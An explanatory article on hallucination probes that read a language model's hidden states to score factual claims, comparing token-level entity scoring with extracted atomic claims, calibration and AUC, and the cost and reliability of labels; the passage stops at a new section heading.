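# Hallucination probes trained on short answers and applied to claims in long texts

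## What is a hallucination probe, and what changes when it reads a long text?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, predicting what comes next from everything before it. The result is usually fluent whether or not it is correct, and researchers call the plausible but false parts hallucinations. The term has no settled definition. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 31 different frameworks for hallucination, and itself uses the term for every kind of error, including faulty reasoning. Most work on long texts focuses on a narrower set of errors, such as a wrong date, an invented citation or a false statement about a real person.

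A hallucination probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally as it writes to score how likely the text is to be false. It doesn't use a search engine, and it needs so little computation that it can score each word as the model writes it.

### From tokens to a score

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It may split the year 1816 into "18" and "16". The model has a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state, using the hidden states of the tokens before it. The two models that Azaria and Mitchell (2023) studied in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* have 32 layers, so they compute 32 hidden states for each token, each with 4,096 numbers.

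Although nobody designed those numbers to record whether a sentence is true, Azaria and Mitchell expected them to contain that information, because the truth of a sentence affects what is likely to follow it. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to say that this is an old misconception, while after "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to discuss the other planets. Information about truth therefore helps a model predict the continuation. The model can still write a false sentence because it commits to one token at a time. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", for example, there are few correct ways to finish the sentence.

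The simplest probe is linear. It reads one hidden state *h* and computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Then *b* is added, and σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. For example, if *h* had only two numbers, with h = (1.2, −0.5), w = (1.5, 2.0) and b = −0.4, the total would be 1.8 − 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the score would be 0.60. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula and reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 30 in a 32-layer model.

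To fit the probe, a researcher asks the model thousands of factual questions, records the hidden state at a chosen token of each answer, and labels the answer y = 1 if it is false and y = 0 if it is true. An optimiser then adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. A false answer contributes 0.51 if it scores 0.6 and 2.30 if it scores 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most to the average. The language model itself does not change. Because *b* is unconstrained, the average fitted score on the training set equals the share of false answers in it (0.5 if half are false), but this may not hold on other data.

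Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, a small neural network with three hidden layers, correctly labelled 71% to 83% of sentences as true or false on topics absent from its training data, depending on the language model. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) instead trained a linear probe to predict how widely a model's repeated answers to one question vary in meaning. Orgad and colleagues then showed that correctness probes work best at the tokens of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

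### One birth year in two settings

Suppose a model gives Ada Lovelace's birth year as 1816 instead of 1815. In the short-form setting, the prompt is "In what year was Ada Lovelace born?" and the model writes "1816". In the long-form setting, the prompt asks for a biography, and the second paragraph includes "was born in London in 1816, the daughter of Lord Byron". The error is the same, and a probe can read the final token of "1816" in both cases, but the surrounding text differs in several ways.

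More text precedes a claim in a long response. About a dozen tokens come before the bare answer, nearly all of them from the question, while several hundred may come before the year in the biography, and the hidden state is computed from all of them. Azaria and Mitchell, who ran each of their sentences through the model separately, warned that in a longer response the hidden states would contain traces of both correct and incorrect statements. They suggested subtracting the values recorded after the previous statement to isolate the latest one, but did not try it.

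A claim in a long text also has other claims around it. The bare answer makes one claim, but the biography's sentence also correctly places the birth in London and names the father, and the whole text may make dozens of claims. A single verdict on the response is therefore of little use to a reader who wants to know which parts to trust. The meaning of "long-form" varies, however. Kossen and colleagues use it for one-sentence answers of about 100 characters, compared with about 15 for their short ones, and an answer of that length still makes a single main claim.

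A bare answer has obvious boundaries because it is the entire output. In the biography, someone must decide whether to score "1816", "in 1816" or "born in London in 1816". This difficulty begins as soon as a model replies in full sentences, and Orgad and colleagues had to use a language model to pick out the answer's tokens. Obeso and colleagues asked their annotation system to mark entities such as names and dates, but found that it sometimes marked whole phrases. In a legal text, for example, it marked "at his residence in San Diego", which was an invented detail but not really an entity.

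The share of false items, the base rate, also changes. Azaria and Mitchell composed their sentences so that about half were false. In free writing, the rate depends on the model and the subject. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, broke machine-written biographies into single statements and found that 28.6% were false for Llama-3.1 70B and 66.5% for the much smaller Llama-3.2 3B. The base rate can change even when the questions stay the same. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each question in one quiz set, the share of false answers from Llama-2-7B fell from 74% to 22%.

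Finally, long texts need a different way to check what is true. Quiz sets come with answers, so a program can compare a model's answer with the listed one, such as "1816" with "1815". A freely written biography has no such list, so Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search to check the claims, and Han and colleagues used automated checkers that look up each statement in Wikipedia or on the web.

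### Entity spans and atomic claims

Researchers score parts of a long text using one of two units, entity spans or atomic claims. An entity span is the run of tokens that forms one name, date, number, place or citation, such as "18" and "16" in their original position in the example biography. An atomic claim is a single checkable statement extracted from the text, such as "Ada Lovelace was born in 1816". The biography doesn't contain this exact sentence. An auxiliary language model writes it once the text is finished, and the probe reads the hidden states for the new sentence.

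Obeso and colleagues chose entities because a probe can score them as they appear, usually by giving the whole span the highest score of any token in it. But entity scores can miss a false relation between real entities. If a biography called Ada Lovelace the daughter of Percy Shelley, both names would belong to real people and only the relation would be false. An atomic claim states the relation explicitly, but it is available only after the text it comes from has been written, and it depends on how well the auxiliary model splits up that text.

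Probes also differ in whether a high score means "probably true" or "probably false". In an example from Han and colleagues, a biography of the linguist Alexander Vovin yields the false claim that he was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Their probe returns 0.4838, the estimated probability that the claim is true. On the scale of Obeso and colleagues, where a high score means "probably false", that would be 1 − 0.4838, or about 0.52. Azaria and Mitchell's scores, like those of Han and colleagues, are higher for claims judged more likely to be true.

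### Ranking and calibration

Most evaluations of probes report AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen false item scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Recall at 10% false positives is closer to what a user would notice. It is the share of false items the probe catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 10% of the true ones. The two measures can rank probes differently. On a set of mathematics problems answered by Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues compared their linear probe with a LoRA probe, which is trained together with small added weights in the language model. The LoRA probe had the higher AUC (0.875 against 0.864) but the lower recall (65% against 69%).

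Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. Calibration depends on their values. If a probe is calibrated, about 70% of the items it scores 0.7 are false. Here are ten invented items, half of them false, with a set of scores and the same scores halved.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In fact | false | false | false | true | false | true | false | true | true | true |
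| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Halved | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

There are 25 ways to pair a false item with a true one, and the false item scores higher in 22 of them. In the other three, D scores above E, D above G, and F above G. The AUC is 22/25 = 0.88 in both rows because halving doesn't change the order of the items. Recall at 10% false positives is also the same in both rows. With five true items, one wrong flag would be a 20% false positive rate, so none is allowed. The lowest threshold that avoids a wrong flag catches A, B and C, which is 60% of the false items.

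Expected calibration error measures how far a probe's scores are from the actual share of false items. It sorts the items into groups by score, takes the absolute difference between the average score and the share of false items in each group, and averages these differences, weighting each group by its size. In the original row, items A to E average 0.80 and four of the five are false, while items F to J average 0.20 and one of the five is false, so the error is 0. Halving the scores lowers the averages to 0.40 and 0.10, but the shares of false items remain 80% and 20%, so the error rises to 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25. As a result, a rule that flags everything above 0.5 catches four of the five false items with the original scores and none with the halved ones. Real evaluations use far more items and usually more groups, and the result depends somewhat on how the evaluator draws the groups.

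Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier on sentences they had composed, then applied it to 245 sentences that the language model OPT-6.7b had written. Of these, 48.6% were true, but the classifier called about 70% true. At their best layer the AUC was 0.76, yet a cut-off of 0.5 gave only 64% accuracy. When they chose the cut-off on a separate portion of the sentences, it averaged 0.88 and accuracy rose to 71%. These were single sentences, so a probe's scale can shift even when the text is short. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) nonetheless includes Azaria and Mitchell's classifier in its comparison and uses its output probabilities directly as confidence scores.

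A change in the base rate alone can change what a probe's score means. Suppose a probe is calibrated on data where half the items are false, and only the proportion of false items changes when it is applied elsewhere, not the distribution of its scores on true or false items. A score of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. In the biographies by Llama-3.1 70B, the odds that a claim is false are 0.286 to 0.714, or 0.40. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.93, so a claim that scores 0.7 would have a 48% probability of being false. For Llama-3.2 3B, the same calculation gives 82%. AUC would not show this difference because, as Kossen and colleagues note, it is insensitive to class frequencies. The hidden states probably change too, so the true shift could be larger or smaller.

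### The price of labels

Researchers train probes on short answers mostly because the labels cost less. Question sets with known answers already exist, and checking a reply against them costs almost nothing. Han and colleagues measured a search-based checker for long texts at about $6.60 per 1,000 claims, two-thirds of it for search queries. At that rate, labeling a biography with thirty claims costs about 20 cents, and labeling ten thousand biographies costs about $2,000. A company could afford that, but it is a significant expense for a university group that wants to try many models, and the labels still contain errors. Obeso and colleagues call their own annotation method expensive, and say that a probe trained only on short answers would avoid the expense if it worked on long texts.

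Training a probe on short answers may save less on labelling than it seems to. A probe's weights fit the hidden states of one language model, so each new model needs a new probe, but not necessarily new labels. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on labelled text that Llama-3.1-8B had written, and its AUC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own text. They have published their datasets, so a developer can start from existing long-form labels.

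## How is a score given to a name or a claim inside a long text?

A model writing a biography of Ada Lovelace has reached "was born in London in 18" and now adds "16". Obeso and colleagues' probe scores this token before the model generates the next one. Han and colleagues' probe scores the extracted claim "Ada Lovelace was born in 1816." after the biography is complete. The two probes can use equally simple classifiers, but they read different hidden states, which affects their speed, how much compute they need, and probably which errors they can catch.

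### Scoring each token as it appears

Obeso and colleagues apply the linear formula to the hidden state of every token and get a score p_i for token i. For Llama-3.1-8B this takes 4,096 multiplications per token, which is negligible next to the billions that the model needs to produce the token. An entity span then receives the highest score of any token in it (the span-max rule):

score(s) = max p_i, over all tokens i in span s.

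Training is harder than scoring because the labels belong to spans while the scores belong to tokens. The obvious solution is to copy each span's label to all of its tokens. But consider the span "born in 2002" when the person was born in 2001. The tokens "born", "in" and "20" are all correct, and only "02" carries the error. With copied labels, the optimiser would push up the score of the word "born". Obeso and colleagues therefore use a loss with two terms:

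L = (1 − ω) · Σ_i w_i · BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω · Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i over i in s).

BCE(y, p) is the penalty −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] from the previous section. The first sum runs over every token in the text and the second over every annotated span. The label y_s is 1 for a false span and 0 for a true one. A token inside a span takes the span's label, and a token outside all spans, called a background token, gets the label 0. The weight w_i is 10 for tokens inside a span and 1 for background tokens.

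Suppose the claim "born in 2002" is false and its four tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The token-wise penalties are 2.30, 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11, which add up to 6.32, or 63.2 after the tenfold weighting. Nearly all of this comes from the three correct tokens, even though the probe gave the wrong token, "02", a high score. The span-max term uses only the highest score, 0.9, and gives a penalty of 0.11. If the claim were true, the span-max penalty would be 2.30, and the optimiser would have to lower the score of "02" and of any other token that then became the highest. The span-max penalty is therefore small for a false span when at least one token scores high, and for a true span only when every token scores low.

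The parameter ω moves from 0 to 1 during training, so the token-wise term dominates at first and the span-max term at the end. The span-max term gives a training signal only to the highest-scoring token in each span, and in an untrained probe that token is more or less arbitrary. The token-wise term gives every token a signal and gets the probe to a reasonable starting point.

The tenfold weight is needed because background tokens greatly outnumber the others, and a probe could otherwise achieve a low loss by scoring everything near 0. It also helps with false names that the annotator overlooked. These count as background with label 0, but at a weight of 1, flagging one adds little to the loss. Once ω reaches 1, background tokens drop out of the loss, so nothing in the last stage of training keeps scores low for the text between spans.

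The team trained its main probes on about 25,000 texts, including both long responses and short quiz answers. On new prompts from LongFact, a set of questions that ask for detailed factual answers, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.854 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.867 for Llama-3.3-70B. At a 10% false positive rate, it caught 59% and 65% of the false entities. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions absent from the training data, the AUCs were 0.856 and 0.873. The team also tested semantic entropy by cutting the text just before each entity, having the model write ten alternative continuations, and measuring how widely they varied in meaning. This method needs far more computation, and its AUCs on LongFact were only 0.72 and 0.71.

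### Changing the language model, or the classifier

The weights that a LoRA probe adds to the language model sit in all the layers below the probe. Detection improves because the hidden states themselves adapt to the task. However, the model also uses these hidden states to choose its next word, so its writing changes too. Obeso and colleagues limit the change with a penalty:

L_total = (1 − λ) · L_probe + λ · L_reg.

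Two versions of L_reg were tested. One is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and the other is the KL divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities of the modified model, π, with those of the original, π₀. At each position, the KL divergence is the sum over the vocabulary of π(v) · log(π(v)/π₀(v)), and its average over positions is 0 only if the two models give the same probabilities. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1, as judge, preferred the modified model's answers to the original's, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

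| Probe | AUC on LongFact | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (model unchanged) | 0.854 | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.894 | 0.1048 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| LoRA, next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.894 | 0.0502 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.890 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

The KL penalty lowers AUC by 0.004 and reduces the divergence by a factor of about 23, a very good tradeoff that Obeso and colleagues recommend. Most of their LoRA results nonetheless come from the setting in the third row, where the judge preferred the original model about two times in three. The AUCs are still valid because the probes scored text that the original model had written. But the last row is the relevant one for a developer who wants the added weights active while the model writes. The alternative is to run the modified model separately to score the original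 model's text, which roughly doubles the computation.

A probe can also be made more flexible without changing the language model. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear formula with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that passes the hidden state through several layers of weights with nonlinear functions between them. They trained both kinds of probe on Qwen2.5-7B, using long texts annotated with Obeso and colleagues' method. In their results table, the MLP probe has a higher AUC than the linear probe on LongFact (0.953 against 0.902) but a slightly lower one on HealthBench (0.955 against 0.965).

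These figures are probably not AUCs at all. In all eight rows for probes, the AUC is identical to the accuracy to four decimal places, although the two measure different things. There is a way to check which one the numbers are. If P is precision (the share of flagged tokens that really are false), R is recall and π is the share of false tokens in the data, then

1 − accuracy = π · [(1 − R) + R · (1 − P)/P].

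On HealthBench, the published precision and recall give π = 2.9% for both probes, as expected if the disputed numbers are accuracies on the same tokens. A probe that never flagged anything would then be 97.1% accurate, higher than either probe. On LongFact, the same calculation gives 18% for the linear probe and 9% for the MLP, so at least one of those figures must be wrong if both probes scored the same tokens. The results for the simple uncertainty baselines also look suspicious, because most have AUCs below 0.5, while similar baselines reached 0.71 to 0.76 in the LongFact tests of Obeso and colleagues.

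At a 10% false positive rate, the MLP probe's recall is about 1 percentage point higher than the linear probe's on LongFact (70% against 69%), and 3 points higher on both an enlarged version of LongFact and HealthBench. On the quiz set TriviaQA, the MLP probe's recall is 69%, against 17% for the linear probe. That gap may be due to a weak linear baseline, since the linear probe of Obeso and colleagues caught 76% on TriviaQA. However, their probe's training data included quiz answers, and they counted whole answers rather than tokens. Han and colleagues also tried a nonlinear classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, and found it only marginally better than a linear one. So far there is little reason to prefer a nonlinear classifier for long texts.

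### The bias towards long spans

If a span's score is the maximum of its token scores, longer spans tend to score higher. Suppose each token of a true span has a 2% chance of scoring above the threshold by mistake, independently of the others. A span of n tokens then has a false alarm probability of 1 − 0.98^n, which is 2% for one token, 9.6% for 5 and 23.1% for 13. In the data that Obeso and colleagues examined, the median span has 5 tokens and the 90th percentile has 13. A true 13-token journal reference would be flagged more than twice as often as a true 5-token name, although the probe is equally good at judging the tokens of both. To bring the false alarm rate of the 13-token span down to 9.6%, the rate per token would have to fall to about 0.8%.

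In practice, token scores are correlated because the hidden states of neighbouring tokens come from almost the same text. If the scores within a span rose and fell together perfectly, the 13-token span would have the same 2% false-alarm rate as a single token. With ordinary positive correlation, the rate is between 2% and 23.1%. Training with the span-max term also helps, since it penalises the highest-scoring token of every true span. A probe trained on one token per answer, like Azaria and Mitchell's, has not been trained with this penalty, so applying the span-max rule to it could produce many false alarms on long spans.

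The bias toward long spans may also inflate the AUC. Obeso and colleagues found that many of the longest spans contained relational errors, such as a claim that the Senate never ratified a treaty because of one senator's opposition. Their annotator marks the whole phrase because no single name is wrong. If long spans are false more often than short ones, a rule that gives long spans higher scores will rank them correctly because of their length. Comparing only spans of equal length would show how large this effect is.

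Averaging the token scores instead gives only 0.33 in the "born in 2002" example, because the correct tokens' low scores pull the average down. As a compromise, Liang and Wang's training loss uses a weighted average in which higher-scoring tokens have exponentially larger weights. Applied to the log-odds of the four example scores, such an average gives 0.88, close to the maximum of 0.9. This weighted average depends less on one stray token than the maximum does. When Liang and Wang removed the span term from their loss, recall at a 10% false positive rate fell by 17 percentage points, so some kind of span-level training appears to matter.

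### Finding the spans without an annotator

All the entity-level figures from Obeso and colleagues depend on an annotator that has already marked where each entity begins and ends. A system in use has no such annotator, so it must determine which tokens belong together, and its token scores include scores for the text between entities.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the company Goodfire AI, uses two probes on Gemma-3-12B to find entities and score them. The localisation probe is a small four-layer transformer that reads the hidden states of the current and earlier tokens. For each token, it predicts whether that token belongs to the same entity as the one before it, and a run of positive predictions forms a span. The classification probe then reads the hidden states of all tokens in the span, from two layers of the language model, and estimates whether the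 entity is false. It combines the tokens using attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the hidden states and add up to 1, instead of taking the maximum. A long span therefore doesn't automatically get more chances to be flagged, though the probe can still learn to put nearly all the weight on one token. Scoring is slightly delayed because the system has to wait for the entity to end.

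The classification probe had an AUC of 0.94 on spans marked by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also supplied the labels. The team then ran both probes on new text with a fixed threshold of 0.7. Precision was 0.85 and recall 0.56 when the system inserted corrections into the text as it was being written, and 0.88 and 0.61 when it stored them separately. In the second setting, a typical text had about 63 entities, about 16 of them false. The probes caught 9 or 10 of the false entities and wrongly flagged one or two true ones.

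The AUC of 0.94 and the recall of 0.61 at one threshold are different measures, so the gap between them does not directly show a loss of accuracy. But the live test was harder in two ways. An entity could go undetected because the localisation probe missed it or cut it in the wrong place, and the hidden states came from a version of Gemma that had been trained further after the probes were fitted. The precision figure is somewhat generous because, when a flag matched no false entity on the grader's list, Prasad and colleagues had a model with web search recheck the flagged text and counted the flag as correct if the text turned out to be false.

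### Rewriting the text as separate claims

Han and colleagues avoid the problem of tokens and spans by having the probe read a new text. Their method works as follows:

1. The language model writes its response, which in their experiments has at most 512 tokens.
2. An auxiliary model (GPT-4o-mini) splits the response into atomic claims, replaces pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense by itself, and records which stretch of the response each claim came from.
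3. A language model reads each claim separately. This reader can be the model that wrote the response or a smaller one.
4. The probe takes the hidden state of the claim's last token and computes the probability that the claim is true.
5. The program attaches this score to the original stretch of text. If two claims share a token, the claim detected first keeps it.

The probe is trained on claims that are put through the same steps and labelled by an automated checker. Training minimises the average log loss plus λ · Σ|w_j|. The second term penalises every nonzero weight, so the fitted probe uses only some of the numbers in the hidden state.

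In validation tests on Llama-3.1 8B, the probe worked best at the last token of a claim, where the AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.77 at the token before it and 0.55 at the first. The first token is usually the start of a name, and nothing that could be false has appeared yet. The last token is normally a full stop, so its hidden state is computed after the whole claim, and the punctuation is the same from one claim to the next. The best layer for this model was 14 of 32. For the same model, Obeso and colleagues use layer 30 by default, and Liang and Wang's automated search chose layer 22. The best layer probably depends on whether the probe reads a full stop or a name in the middle of a sentence, but the three teams also used different training data.

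Han and colleagues call their main results "in-domain", but they trained the probes on answers about the varied subjects in LongFact and tested them on biographies of 30 people. The same model wrote both sets of text, but the subjects and the automated checker that supplied the labels were different. For Llama-3.1 8B, the AUC fell from 0.80 on held-out claims like those used in training to 0.75 on the biographies. When the team reversed the two datasets, it fell from 0.86 to 0.71.

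The table gives each probe's AUC by who wrote the biographies. The first column of scores tests the change of subject. The other columns also change the writer, except where Llama-3.1 405B reads its own text. Human annotators labeled the ChatGPT texts.

| Model that reads the claims | Biographies by the same model | By Llama-3.1 405B | By GPT-4o-mini | By ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.726 | 0.700 | 0.625 | 0.689 |
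| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.736 | 0.767 | 0.653 | 0.698 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.745 | 0.773 | 0.691 | 0.650 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.708 | not tested |

Larger models do better in the first column, as Han and colleagues emphasise, but a model with 135 times as many weights gains only 0.03. Each figure has a stated uncertainty of about 0.01, so neighbouring rows are hard to tell apart. The order changes on ChatGPT's biographies, where the 70B model does worst. All of the probes scored lower still on text by Perplexity AI, a service that searches the web before it answers, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.63.

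More surprisingly, the second column of scores shows that the 8B and 70B models ranked the 405B model's claims at least as well as the 405B model's own hidden states did. Similarly, the LoRA probes of Obeso and colleagues usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUC when they scored text by a different model. Much of what a probe detects therefore seems to be how plausible a statement is to the model reading it, and the probe doesn't seem to need the hidden states of the model that wrote it.

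### What each method gains and loses

The AUCs of about 0.86 for entities and 0.74 for claims don't show which method is better. Obeso and colleagues used far more training data, and their main test prompts came from the same collections as their training prompts. The two studies also used different units and labels. But the probe from Obeso and colleagues still performed well on medical questions, so the change of subject in the test by Han and colleagues is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

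Token scores let a system act while the model is still writing. Obeso and colleagues tried this on short factual questions, where their program stopped the model and substituted an admission of ignorance as soon as any token passed the threshold. Extracted claims come too late for that, and they also take more computation. The biographies by Llama-3.1 8B yielded about 58 claims each. At 15 tokens per claim, the auxiliary model would have to write some 870 tokens, more than the biography itself contains, and the reader model would then have to process them. This is still a small amount of computation compared with methods that sample many responses. Han and colleagues estimate that their probe needs about a hundredth of the computation of the most demanding sampling method they tested.

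The two methods also differ in how much of the surrounding text affects the hidden state. In the biography, the hidden state at "1816" is affected by any earlier mistakes but not by anything that comes afterwards. This matters when the decisive words come later, as in "In 1816, Ada Lovelace was born", where the probe has to score the year before the model has written what happened in it. The span-max rule cannot correct for this because the later tokens lie outside the span. In an extracted claim, the last token comes after both the year and the event.

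Reading each claim by itself also avoids the mixing of statements that Azaria and Mitchell warned about, but it loses some useful traces of earlier statements. If a biography gives the wrong birth year, the age at death is probably wrong too, and Han and colleagues say their probe ignores this kind of dependence between claims. The auxiliary model can also change the meaning of a claim. If the biography reports a rumour about Lovelace and the extracted claim omits that it was a rumour, the probe will score a statement that the biography never made.

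An extracted claim is a short, complete sentence, much like those Azaria and Mitchell used for training. A probe trained on short statements should therefore transfer more easily to extracted claims than to a name in the middle of a biography.

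## How are labels for long texts produced, and how far can they be trusted?

A probe learns to predict the labels in its training data, even if some are wrong. Labels for answers to quiz questions are nearly always right. To label a biography, an automated system has to find the checkable claims, look each one up and judge whether it is true, and it can make a mistake at each step.

### Short answers, with the uncertain ones removed

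To label short answers, Obeso and colleagues use TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with known answers. The model answers each question five times, with enough randomness that the answers can differ, and a second language model compares each answer with the known one. They keep a question only if all five answers are right or all five are wrong, then balance the two groups so that half the answers are wrong.

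Keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly in all five attempts or in none mostly removes questions that it gets right some of the time. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the question is kept with probability p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵. That is 77% for p = 0.95, 17% for p = 0.7 and 6% for p = 0.5. The model either knows the answers to most of the remaining questions well or doesn't know them at all.

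The labels are clean as a result, since a lucky guess rarely happens five times in a row, but the task is also easier than the long-form one. A biography of a minor politician probably contains many dates that the model would get right on three attempts out of five. These stay in the long-form data, with whatever value the model happened to write. The TriviaQA test questions pass through the same filter as the training questions, so the linear probes' AUCs of 0.918 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 0.948 (Llama-3.3-70B) on TriviaQA were measured on a selected set. That selection probably explains some of their lead over the LongFact AUCs of 0.854 and 0.867.

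### Splitting a text into claims

The older way to label a long text is to split it into claims and check each one. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had three commercial systems write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, split each biography into atomic facts, and freelancers corrected the splits. Other freelancers compared each fact with English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. A biography's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. The team labeled facts rather than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

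This work cost $4 per biography, or 10 to 15 cents per fact. When two freelancers labelled the same text, they agreed on 88% to 96% of facts, depending on which system had written it. This agreement rate is a rough upper limit on what to expect from an automated checker, and even these labels contain errors. The team re-examined 30 facts from Perplexity AI's biographies that annotators had marked as not supported. Of these, 20 conflicted with Wikipedia, though in 7 of those cases the conflict was often only that Wikipedia didn't mention a fact it should have. Of the other 10, 5 were subjective statements, 1 was irrelevant, 1 came from an inconsistency within Wikipedia, and 3 were annotation errors. Annotation errors usually occurred when a fact did not appear on the person's own page. The proportion of bad labels among facts marked as not supported is probably higher for Perplexity AI than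 for the other systems, because it searches the web and makes fewer real errors.

Min, Krishna and colleagues also built an automated version, which retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether the fact is true or false. For each of the three systems, the best variant came within 2 percentage points of the human score. That score is an average over many facts, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If 40 of 100 facts are false, and a checker labels 10 true facts as false and 10 false facts as true, it still reports 40% even though 20 of its labels are wrong. An average is enough for comparing language models, but a probe is trained on the individual labels. ChatGPT judged single facts more accurately than the variant that came closest on average, but most of its mistakes were labeling unsupported facts as supported.

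Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with web search in SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which they published in 2024 together with LongFact. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE splits a response into facts and has GPT-3.5 check them with Google searches. The choice of source matters more for false claims than for true ones. When the *FactAlign* (2024) team replaced Google with Wikipedia, their counts of supported facts per response had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, but their counts of unsupported facts had a correlation of only 0.82. The team considered the change very small, but it is more of a concern for training a probe, because a correlation of 0.82 leaves about a third of the variance in the unsupported counts unexplained.

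Both checkers also return a verdict on every claim. Song, Kim and Iyyer object in *VeriScore* that much ordinary writing contains claims that nobody could plausibly prove true or false, so a checker that must judge every claim will label some of these arbitrarily. Biographies contain fewer such claims than essays or advice, which is one reason Min, Krishna and colleagues chose them.

Han and colleagues treat the verdicts of such checkers as ground truth. They measured a cost of $6.60 per 1,000 claims, about a fifteenth of the human price or less. But their training labels come from web search and their test labels from Wikipedia, so some of the fall in AUC when the probe moves to biographies may reflect differences between the checkers rather than a weakness in the probe.

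Claim labels are hard to use with a probe that reads the original text, because there is no natural way to convert them into a single label for each token. Suppose the Lovelace biography says "She was born in London in 1816, the daughter of Lord Byron". The claims would be "Ada Lovelace was born in London", "Ada Lovelace was born in 1816" and "Ada Lovelace was the daughter of Lord Byron", and only the one about 1816 is false. The word "born" belongs to both a true claim and a false one, and the name "Ada Lovelace" does not occur in the sentence. The probe of Han and colleagues avoids the problem by reading the rewritten claims. It gives one score per claim, so *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), a study of probes that label every token, leaves it out of its comparison.

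### Marking entities in the original text

Obeso and colleagues keep the original text and label pieces of it. They needed texts with many checkable details but found that LongFact's 2,280 prompts often produced vague answers, so they wrote LongFact++, which is about ten times larger and has four types of prompt.

| Type of prompt | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on specific topics | about 20,000 | 1,000 narrow topics in fields such as medicine, law and history, with 20 questions each |
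| Biographies | 500 | names from Min, Krishna and colleagues |
| Requests for references | about 1,000 | research topics, with an instruction to cite sources throughout |
| Legal cases | 500 | Wikipedia's list of landmark US court decisions |

The team limited the legal prompts to famous cases because models often refused to discuss obscure ones. They also added an instruction to give as many names, numbers and dates as possible, so the texts probably contain more false entities than ordinary conversations, which helps with training but makes their rate of false entities a poor guide to everyday use.

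An annotator, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with web search, then processes each text in a single prompt:

1. It picks out people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations, and copies the shortest span that contains each one.
2. It searches the web for evidence.
3. It labels each span "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". To be supported, an entity has to be right in its sentence, and not merely real, so a false relation between real entities can also fail.
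4. A program looks for each copied span in the original text and discards any span that it cannot find.

The last step, exact matching, is needed because the annotator sometimes invents things too. In one case it flagged a figure in a sentence about an investment in Facebook, although the text never mentioned the investor. Matching removes such spans but doesn't check whether the labels on the remaining spans are right.

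Before training, the team merges "Insufficient Information" with "Not Supported", so both count as false. Under the prompt, the annotator must be sceptical of specific or obscure claims and must not guess, so a true but little-known fact can easily be labelled "Insufficient Information" and then count as a hallucination. Missing evidence seems to be a common problem. *PROBE* (Zhang, Belcak and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking of text into four steps and shows that language models struggled mainly with finding the evidence. A probe trained on the merged labels may learn to flag obscurity as well as falsehood. The two often go together, but the difference matters to a specialist who asks only about obscure things.

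Labeling each text costs about $0.70 and takes about 45 seconds, and the team annotates many texts in parallel. The training set has about 22,000 long texts, so its labels cost roughly $15,400. That is cheap compared with human annotation but expensive compared with fitting the probe, which takes less than two hours on one graphics processor even for the LoRA version.

### Other ways to label the same words

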